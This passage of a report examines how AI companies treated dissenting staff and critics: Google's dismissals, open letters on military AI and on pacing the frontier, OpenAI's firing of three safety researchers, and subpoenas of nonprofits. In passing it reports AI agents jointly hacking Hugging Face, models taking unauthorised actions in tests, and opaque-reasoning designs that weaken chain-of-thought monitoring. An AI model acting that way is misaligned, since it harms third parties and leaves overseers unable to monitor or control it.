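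No court or labour board appears to have ruled on her departure. Section 7 probably would not have helped her much, though this is an inference. Her message to colleagues was closer to protected activity than the paper, which concerned a product, because the message concerned discrimination at work and called for collective action. But she ran a team, so Google could have argued that she was a supervisor and therefore not protected. Colleagues who signed the letter and managed no staff had a better claim to protection.

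### The sit-ins of 2024

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. The protesters said that the Israeli military was using the technology to kill people in Gaza, which Google denied.

Google began dismissing people the next day. In all, it dismissed or placed on leave about 50 people, according to the charge that workers later filed. According to HR Dive, a Google spokesperson told ESG Dive that the company had confirmed that every person it dismissed was "directly and definitively involved in disruption inside our buildings" and that colleagues had felt threatened. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the sit-ins, said that Google had also fired people who took no direct part,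 and that no executive had responded to its concerns in three years.

The workers filed their charge on 29 April and asked for their jobs back. According to Claims Journal, they argued that they had protested over their "terms and conditions of work". The NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) lists a retaliation charge filed in New York that day, which is almost certainly theirs. The charge was still open in April 2025, and no decision appears to have become public since.

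The dismissed workers have to tie a protest about a customer to their own working conditions, and their case is harder because they occupied their employer's offices. Courts have long allowed employers to dismiss workers who seize company property, although the National Labor Relations Board sometimes protects short, peaceful work stoppages on site. People who only supported the protest would have a stronger case, so it matters whether Google identified the participants correctly.

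SpaceX employees have since lost access to the labour board. In February 2026 the board dropped its case over engineers whom SpaceX had fired after they wrote an open letter. The National Mediation Board, which handles labour relations at railways and airlines, had advised that SpaceX fell under its jurisdiction because "space transport includes air travel", according to Proskauer, a law firm. The law for those industries has no equivalent protection for group protest. SpaceX has also absorbed xAI, a frontier AI developer, and nobody has yet tested whether the same reasoning applies to its AI staff.

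### The February letter on military use

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful" purposes, because it wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time. Employees of both companies signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to hold to the same limits. They accused the Pentagon of playing the companies against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

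The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified that every signatory was a current employee but let people sign without making their names public. About half did so, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Outsiders can count the dissenters this way if they trust the organisers' checks, and employers don't get a full list as long as the organisers keep the names safe.

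The letter had just over 200 signatures on 26 February and nearly 900 by 10 March. The best breakdown by company, in the blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), counted 573 signatories from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees, so the 573 were about 0.3 per cent of its workforce. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote separately to Dean, by then the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder. Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They signed in a personal capacity.

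Neither company did what the letter asked. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, and at least one senior employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over it. Altman later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. In the spring, Google agreed to let the military use its AI for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a new letter against that deal, later rising to about 1,000. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the agreement "shameful". There are no public reports that either company punished anyone for signing.

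### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement about automating AI research. They warned that AI systems might soon speed up their own development so much that no one could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort*.

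The signatories argued that no company could safely slow down alone while its rivals continued, and they did not ask any company to do so yet. They included senior executives such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI later dismissed, also signed.

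A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous.

| Employer | February letter (28 February) | Pacing the Frontier (28 July) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 573 | 191 |
| OpenAI | 93 | 330 |
| Anthropic | Not among the companies addressed | 533 |
| Meta | Not among the companies addressed | 62 |

Less than a quarter of the July signatories withheld their names, compared with about half in February. Signatories may have felt safer in July because their own executives had signed. Turnout also varied with the employers' positions. A rough estimate relayed in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* is that 9.8 per cent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind.

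OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research, published the month before, had reached a similar conclusion. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September the list had passed 1,300 names, and Fortune (2026) attributed later pauses in training at both companies partly to such concerns among staff. The more immediate reason was that the companies were investigating unauthorised actions their models had taken during tests.

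Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi thought the statement was deliberately and wisely vague, because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could all sign it.

### Why companies punished some protests and endorsed others

Outsiders can't observe managers' motives, so every explanation here is an inference from a few cases.

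Google would say it dismissed staff in 2019 and 2024 for their conduct. By its account, they had opened documents without a work reason, altered a security tool or occupied offices, whereas signing a letter breaks no such rule. This explanation fits most of the record, including the fact that no dismissals were reported over the 2026 letters. It doesn't explain Gebru's departure well, and the labour board's prosecutors thought the 2019 rules were partly a pretext.

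Cost to the company better explains which demands succeeded. The pacing statement was addressed to Washington, required nothing immediate from employers, and would also bind their competitors. The February letter asked Google and OpenAI to turn down a powerful customer, just as the government was punishing Anthropic for doing so. Giving up Maven also meant losing a contract, but in 2018 Google was more afraid of losing engineers. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and automation have since weakened the threat of engineers leaving.

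Staff are probably also safer from dismissal when many of them protest together and some are senior. A company that can dismiss five organisers can hardly dismiss several hundred people including its chief scientist, so this protection is weakest for whoever objects first.

The law probably gave the July signatories little protection. The executives among them were supervisors or managers, and the statement was about public safety. Ordinary researchers could argue that automated AI research threatens their own jobs, which would bring their case closer to *Eastex*, but the statement did not mention jobs, so a researcher dismissed for signing it would have had a weak claim under section 7.

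## OpenAI's leak investigation and the firing of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating who had leaked details of its newest model. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they shared no secrets and were fired for pressing safety concerns and working with outsiders. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July, with no reported punishment. If the researchers are right, then, OpenAI objected to something more specific than public criticism.

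### A dispute about readable reasoning

Since late 2024 OpenAI has built reasoning models, which write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. People can read these steps and sometimes see a model planning something it should not do. OpenAI's staff relied on these chains of thought to investigate the July 2026 breach, in which hundreds of the company's AI agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, another AI company.

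A developer can also build a model that does more of its reasoning internally, by feeding its intermediate numbers back through its network and writing text only afterwards. This technique, often called opaque recurrence, may let a model solve harder problems, but nobody can read the numbers as they would a sentence.

Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper that urged developers to keep the chain of thought readable. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August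 Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

The three were outspoken in public too. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 per cent.

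### From the leak to the dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI, in a letter released by his office (2026), how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight of its agents. He said OpenAI had already acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor. The public therefore knew the safety consequence from OpenAI itself, and the company had only the engineering behind it left to protect.

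Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to delete automatically.

About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company's head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out.

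OpenAI at first confirmed the dismissals to the press without naming anyone. The researchers then wrote to the board and the company's safety bodies, and published their letter on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and to maintain open dialogue between its safety researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

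A research leader told staff on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In a public reply on 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has since referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without giving details, according to The Hans India.

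None of the three appears to have brought a public legal claim. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The lawsuit is not about the dismissals, but the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, so his office may seek records about how OpenAI treated staff who objected.

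### The two accounts

| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What neither side has documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information shared | The three broke clear policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside and were not The Information's source. | What the information was, who received it and when. |
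| Contact with Greenblatt | According to Korbak, the company objected to his use of "unsanctioned channels". | OpenAI authorised Balesni to speak with Greenblatt about the proposal. Korbak's job included talking to the outside investigators, and Greenblatt was one of them. | The authorisation and its limits. |
| Signal | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. | The deleted messages, the text of the policy, and whether colleagues did the same. |
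| The executive's email | OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened the inbox, by her account. A spokeswoman later said the access itself was not a problem. | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. | The access records, her requests to the IT department, and what exactly OpenAI objected to. |
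| Reasons for dismissal | The company keeps individual employment matters private. | Managers gave only brief, spoken reasons. | Any written finding. |

OpenAI's public statements accuse the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information, which doesn't necessarily mean giving it to a reporter. An employee could break the rules by describing a secret design to an outside researcher who told nobody else. The three deny being The Information's source, which doesn't answer OpenAI's charge, but they have also made a broader denial that does. Greenblatt also denies giving the site confidential information.

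Greenblatt's changing roles make it harder to tell what contact OpenAI had authorised. He began the summer as an outside advocate at Redwood. METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face breach, then contracted him to help examine the agents' logs, and has since hired him. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that inquiry and says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. Balesni says he had permission to speak with Greenblatt about the monitoring proposal and gave him a version without company secrets. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI had approved contact with Greenblatt for two purposes, and the dispute is about which subjects and channels the approval covered. An employee who moved from one subject to the other in a single conversation could easily have gone beyond what OpenAI had approved without noticing.

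Signal's encryption and automatic deletion protect sensitive conversations if someone steals or hacks a phone. But they also prevent an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider about a serious incident, so it's reasonable for a company to want such discussions on systems that keep records. Deletion also hurt the researchers because the missing messages might have cleared them, but the absence of those messages isn't evidence of what they contained.

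The case against Wang looks the weakest on the public record. She says that her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own and she could not tell them apart. She also says that she had asked for the access to be removed nearly a year earlier, and asked again after opening the sensitive email. OpenAI could easily check its IT records for these requests. Its spokeswoman said that the access was not the problem, which may mean that the company objected to what Wang did with the inbox, but it has not said what that was.

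A company can have good reasons for withholding details from the public, since publishing them might reveal the secret it is trying to protect or expose it to a defamation claim. Neither reason prevents OpenAI from telling the three researchers privately in writing what they did wrong, which Balesni has invited it to do.

### How a company traces a leak

An investigator usually starts with the published story and lists the facts that only insiders could have known. The investigator then checks access logs to see who opened the documents containing those facts. Someone who opened all of them and had contact with the reporter or a likely intermediary becomes a suspect.

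Checking access logs works best when few people can see the secret. For years, anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. When hundreds of people can open a file, the log narrows the search very little. It also won't identify anyone who learned the secret in conversation. A log can also mislead, because a phone that automatically fetches mail from a shared inbox may create a record of access even if its owner read nothing.

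OpenAI could have checked Korbak's Slack exchanges with Greenblatt without asking him, because they were on a company system. It could not do the same with Signal, which encrypts messages so that only the participants' devices can decrypt them. The investigators needed one of the phones to see those conversations.

The Information has reported that OpenAI's security staff use a version of ChatGPT to help trace leaks. Such a tool can compare an article with thousands of internal documents and messages and suggest where the article's facts came from, which would take a person weeks. It can also point to the wrong employee, because two people may describe the same project in similar words. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used such a tool on the three researchers. They and the company have described only phone inspection and interviews.

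### What California law lets an employer ask for

Section 980 of the California Labor Code restricts what employers may demand from an employee's private accounts. It uses the term "personal social media", but defines social media broadly enough to include text messages, instant messages and email. Signal chats therefore fall within it. An employer may not require or request that an employee:

- disclose a username or password for getting into personal social media;
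- open personal social media in the employer's presence;
- divulge any personal social media, unless the exception for investigations applies.

The exception preserves an employer's existing right to ask for material it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking by an employee. The employer may use the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

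OpenAI has a good argument that the exception covered a request for the chats with Greenblatt. It was investigating a suspected leak, its investigators had a named suspect, and the researchers were in contact with him. A request to search everything else on the phones would be much harder to justify. Neither side has said whether the investigators read other conversations, copied anything or kept what they found.

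The way OpenAI asked may also matter. The exception appears in the statute's ban on making employees divulge material, but not in its bans on demanding passwords or making employees open their accounts in front of the employer. On a strict reading, an investigator may ask an employee to hand over relevant messages but may not ask her to unlock her phone and scroll through them while he watches. OpenAI could reply that the exception preserves its existing rights regardless of the rest of the section, and that looking at a screen is the least intrusive way to see a message. The wording is open to argument, so this is not a clear violation.

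Employers may not punish anyone for refusing a request that breaks section 980. The section does not protect an employee who refuses a lawful request, and an employee in a meeting with security staff has little chance to work out whether a request is lawful. California's constitution also gives people a right to privacy that they can assert against private companies, but courts weigh it against the employer's reasons for a search. Protecting a valuable trade secret is a strong reason, at least when the search is narrow.

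### The recorder and the case for security

On 30 September, within days of the dismissals, OpenAI's security team found the hidden recorder in an executive conference room. The company said it had used its own AI models to trace the device and had identified an employee who planted it, according to The Western Journal's *Saudi National Caught by FBI Hiding Bug in Toilet Paper*. It found signs that the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, meant to plant more. OpenAI gradually reduced his access while it worked with the FBI, and dismissed him on 9 October, the day of his arrest. He could face up to five years in prison.

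Prosecutors have since described a possible link to a foreign state. In a memo arguing that Alfozan should stay in custody, they said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He also had a one-way ticket there for 12 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Another court filing alleges that he used an AI tool meant for staff to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Alfozan's lawyers declined to comment, and no court has tested the evidence.

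The conference room hosted discussions of unreleased research, product plans and dealings with government, according to the US Department of Justice. If the allegations are true, an employee with ordinary credentials tried to collect the information OpenAI's leak investigators were trying to protect. Security researchers also used an Anthropic model in July to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reach the company's main code repository, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV. In January a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China.

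OpenAI's critics should therefore accept that it has to investigate leaks, even when the suspects are safety researchers, because a hostile government may steal what a sympathetic employee gives to an outsider. But the recorder can't be why OpenAI began investigating the three researchers, because OpenAI had questioned them before finding it. At most, the discovery made managers less forgiving while they decided what to do.

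Alfozan's lawyers can challenge the allegations against him because prosecutors had to set them out in court, with dates, photographs and messages. The researchers have no comparable document to respond to.

Security at OpenAI was changing at the time. Staff had complained for years that its controls were too lax, according to five people who spoke to Reuters. In August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. The researchers' letter called the Hugging Face inquiry unprecedented, said policies were developed as it went along, and said Balesni acted "within the company's norms as they stood at the time". OpenAI may have started enforcing strict rules on people used to loose ones. If so, the dismissals were harsh and badly handled, but not necessarily retaliation.

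### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relayed a report by The Information. The company did not say publicly what they were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his version two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. Reuters has since reported its title, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". After a hacker broke into the company, he sent the memo to some board members, and managers gave him a formal warning. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after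 removing what he thought was sensitive. He said OpenAI told him that it would have given him a warning for this, but fired him because of the security memo.

*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, notes that he also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Sam Altman in November 2023. OpenAI later told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles Balesni's. Both men removed sensitive details from a safety document before sending it to outsiders, and the company disagreed with them about whether they had removed enough. The similarity may mean that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules against researchers it finds awkward. It may also mean that safety researchers, who often have friends and former colleagues at outside organisations, tend to judge for themselves what is safe to share. By his own account, Aschenbrenner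 at least received a specific explanation, but that explanation made OpenAI look bad, which gives employers a reason to offer fewer details in future cases.

The safety executive who lost her job in January 2026 had opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Her case involves no leak and adds little evidence about how the company treats outside contacts. OpenAI accused her of discrimination, which she denies. That allegation is separate from her objection to the product, so an investigator could in principle establish whether it is true. The allegations and the dissent are harder to separate in the researchers' case.

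### Why motive is hard to prove

For Korbak and Balesni, the alleged misconduct and the safety work were largely the same activity. Korbak's job was to give outside investigators the information they needed, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on a standard, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. A manager would have looked at their messages to Greenblatt whether the aim was to stop a leak or to silence a critic. A manager might also have had both aims, since someone irritated by a colleague's campaign may judge a minor breach more severely and sincerely believe that only the breach mattered.

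Without an admission from OpenAI, its motive has to be inferred from indirect evidence, and the timing is ambiguous. OpenAI dismissed the three within weeks of a damaging story about the issue they had been raising, but it had tolerated their public criticism for months before that. It had also made Korbak its main technical contact for METR after he complained internally that METR would not get enough access, and a company determined to silence him is unlikely to have given him that job.

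OpenAI's explanations for the firings count somewhat against it. The researchers say managers gave each of them a different reason, briefly and only verbally. OpenAI told the public that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, and then that the breach went further than their letter described. These statements are compatible, since each researcher could have broken the policy in a different way. But outsiders can't check the accusation because OpenAI gave no details, and a company using a pretext would say much the same thing.

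Comparing the three with their colleagues would be more informative. OpenAI's security team questioned other employees in the same inquiry, and the company says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. If some of these colleagues had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, the rule about Signal would not explain the dismissals. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if investigators found that only these three had passed on restricted material. The company holds those records, and a court could order it to produce them if someone brings a claim. Whether whistleblower law protected the contacts would be a separate question.

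Balesni himself has suggested an innocent explanation, saying part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That fits the known facts at least as well as a plan to punish dissent does. The public evidence is too limited to justify confidence in either explanation, and it does not show that the three researchers leaked anything.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

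Firing employees can discourage others from speaking, even if the employer had a good reason. Colleagues who don't know which act got the three researchers fired may avoid anything that might resemble it, including work that OpenAI wants them to do.

Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is the most direct evidence available, but it is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute. Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, warned staff in a post that thezvi reproduced that OpenAI could fire them at any moment, but she can't report from inside the company. Current staff said almost nothing in public, which could reflect fear or an ordinary reluctance to discuss colleagues' dismissals.

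Some staff at OpenAI were already cautious before October. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his vested equity by refusing to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, had described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. Measuring what the dismissals changed would require figures from before and after them, such as the number of internal safety reports or the results of an anonymous staff survey, and OpenAI has published neither.

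One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR, has not come true. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This supports OpenAI's claim that it did not object to outside scrutiny as such.

The new arrangements also provide the clearer rules that were requested, but these rules may make employees more cautious. One assessor, Apollo Research, can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees. thezvi reports in *OpenAI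 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

The rule about approved contacts protects secrets and makes clear to employees what they are allowed to do. But an employee who is not on the list and has a concern about their own managers can't take it to Apollo without the company finding out.

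## Outside critics: OpenAI's subpoenas and Anthropic's protest monitoring

A company can dismiss employees who criticise it or hold them to a contract, but it has no such power over outsiders. In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. In 2026 reporters wrote that Anthropic's security staff receive alerts about protests and track people whose behaviour worries them.

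### How a company can demand documents from its critics

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing developer, had filed the lawsuit in federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. In April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of making it "his project to take down OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2025).

Once a federal case is under way, each side can collect evidence from people who have no part in it, using a subpoena. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out the steps:

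1. A lawyer for one side writes the demand and signs it. No judge reads it first, though the lawyer must notify the other side before delivering a demand for documents.
2. Any adult who is not a party to the case can deliver it. Lawyers usually hire a professional, and in some places a sheriff's deputy does the job.
3. The recipient can object in writing, normally within 14 days. An objection suspends the duty to hand over documents, whereas someone who simply ignores a subpoena risks contempt of court.
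4. The side that wants the documents must then ask a judge to enforce the demand, or give up. The recipient can also go to the judge first and ask to have the subpoena cancelled.

The judge considers whether the documents are relevant to a claim or defence, and whether the need for them justifies the work of finding them. The judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and can make the lawyers responsible for it pay the recipient's legal fees.

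Campaign groups have a further defence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members, because exposure would deter people from joining. The federal appeals court that covers California applied similar reasoning to civil lawsuits in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), protecting a political campaign's internal messages about strategy. To get such messages, the other side must show that they are highly relevant and that it cannot obtain the information elsewhere. The protection is weaker for messages a group sends to outsiders, such as legislators or reporters.

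These rules treat recipients fairly well if they can afford a lawyer. A small group has to preserve all messages that might be relevant, search them, and work out which ones it can lawfully withhold. It has to do some of this even if it expects to win.

### What OpenAI asked for

Tyler Johnston learned of OpenAI's subpoena on the evening of 19 August 2025, when his roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). The Midas Project had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since its nonprofit beginnings.

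*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that had urged California's attorney general to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit during the company's restructuring.

The subpoenas that reporters saw requested donor information and all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News. OpenAI had said in the litigation that Musk approached Zuckerberg about joining his bid for OpenAI earlier that year, which may explain why the requests covered Meta.

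Other demands went beyond Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, recipients said that OpenAI wanted their private communications about SB 53, the California AI safety bill that Encode had sponsored. Johnston said his subpoena covered the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers. He also said OpenAI wanted to know which former employees he had spoken to and what they had told him.

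The demand about former employees was probably the most sensitive. Many of them still owed OpenAI a duty of confidentiality, even after it released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI could have learned from a complete answer who had been talking to one of its most persistent critics. Courts can limit this risk by allowing only the lawyers in the case to read sensitive documents, but a former employee deciding whether to speak to Johnston could not count on such an order.

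### OpenAI's reason and the recipients' replies

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether the groups had conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors. He said Encode had become part of the wider case by taking Musk's side in the lawsuit early on. He added that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had only submitted comments on harmonising SB 53 with other standards and had not opposed the bill, The Decoder reported.

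OpenAI had a reasonable basis for questioning Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. A court may want to know who pays for a brief that claims to represent the public interest. Secret funding from Musk would also have supported OpenAI's counterclaim that he was running a campaign against it. Encode denied any contact with him. The other six groups had taken no part in the case, so OpenAI had much weaker grounds for suspecting them.

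The recipients called the subpoenas intimidation. Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all denied taking Musk's money. Calvin had none of the documents about Musk and Meta that OpenAI requested, according to a San Francisco Standard report relayed by Gizmodo. Johnston pointed out that he had criticised Musk's AI company more harshly than OpenAI, and said he would gladly have answered the funding question if asked.

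OpenAI could also have asked Musk for any records of payments to the groups, since as a party to the case he had to hand over relevant documents. The company could fairly argue that it still needed to ask the groups about their donors and contacts with Musk, because he might have paid through intermediaries or left something out, and the groups' own records would show this. But that does not explain why OpenAI needed a nonprofit's conversations with legislators who had nothing to do with him.

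Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get and then negotiate, so the breadth of the demands does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. The timing is also ambiguous. The subpoenas arrived while California's legislature was deciding on SB 53 and OpenAI was trying to complete its restructuring, when distracting its opponents would have helped OpenAI. But they also arrived several months before the trial, when lawyers normally collect evidence.

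Whatever OpenAI intended, its subpoenas harmed the groups that received them. Groups reported legal delays and refusals by insurers. Johnston said that insurers had turned the Midas Project down because of news coverage of the subpoena, and he wondered whether making an organisation uninsurable was another way to restrict its speech. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned this. Publicity was the recipients' best protection against a powerful opponent, but in Johnston's case it seems to have made the damage worse.

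Some OpenAI staff objected. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great", and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He said the company should not become a frightening power. OpenAI did not dismiss him, and in early 2026 it made him its chief futurist. His case is evidence that a senior employee could criticise the company by name over an ongoing legal dispute and keep his job.

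### How the matter ended

No judge appears to have ruled publicly on whether the nonprofits had to comply. OpenAI could send the subpoenas without a court's approval, but trying to enforce them against recipients who objected would normally have produced public court filings. Most likely, OpenAI stopped pursuing at least some of the demands.

OpenAI then won at trial against Musk in the spring of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published any evidence that Musk funded or directed Encode, the Midas Project or the San Francisco Foundation. In 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which had by then become California law.

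This was a reasonably good result for the recipients, but no court ruled on whether the demands were excessive, and OpenAI has faced no publicly known penalty. Another developer with a lawsuit and a plausible theory about its critics' funding could use the same tactic.

### The threats that companies cite

Anthropic took an interest in outsiders for a different reason, the risk of violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, starting a small fire on top of a metal gate. According to the criminal complaint described by Fortune (2026), the suspect then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Police recovered incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail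 attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty.

Five days after the attack, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee who had swiped a badge. He told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest, according to police records cited in The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. The same records describe a job applicant who allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic's employees, and an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund and said he would come to the office with his pistol.

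Liferaft, a company that scans social media for threats on behalf of large corporations, counted seven times as many digital threats against AI executives and data centres in May as in late February. This figure needs some caution because Liferaft sells protection against such threats and the number fell somewhat in June. The police records are better evidence and are alarming on their own.

Most of these incidents had little to do with organised protest. The applicant thought Anthropic had stolen his work, and the customer wanted his money back. But the suspect in the attack on Altman's home seems to have had a political motive, since police say he carried a document advocating the killing of AI executives and investors. OpenAI also locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from a man who had appeared in a press release by the protest group Stop AI the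 year before. A security team therefore has some reason to notice when someone linked to a movement starts talking about violence, but much less reason to collect the names of everyone else in the movement.

### What Anthropic's staff and documents show

In an investigation published by The American Prospect in September 2026, Boguslaw accused Anthropic of taking a "pre-crime" approach to activists. He relied on a podcast, a job advertisement and Anthropic's statements to other newspapers, each of which supports part of his account.

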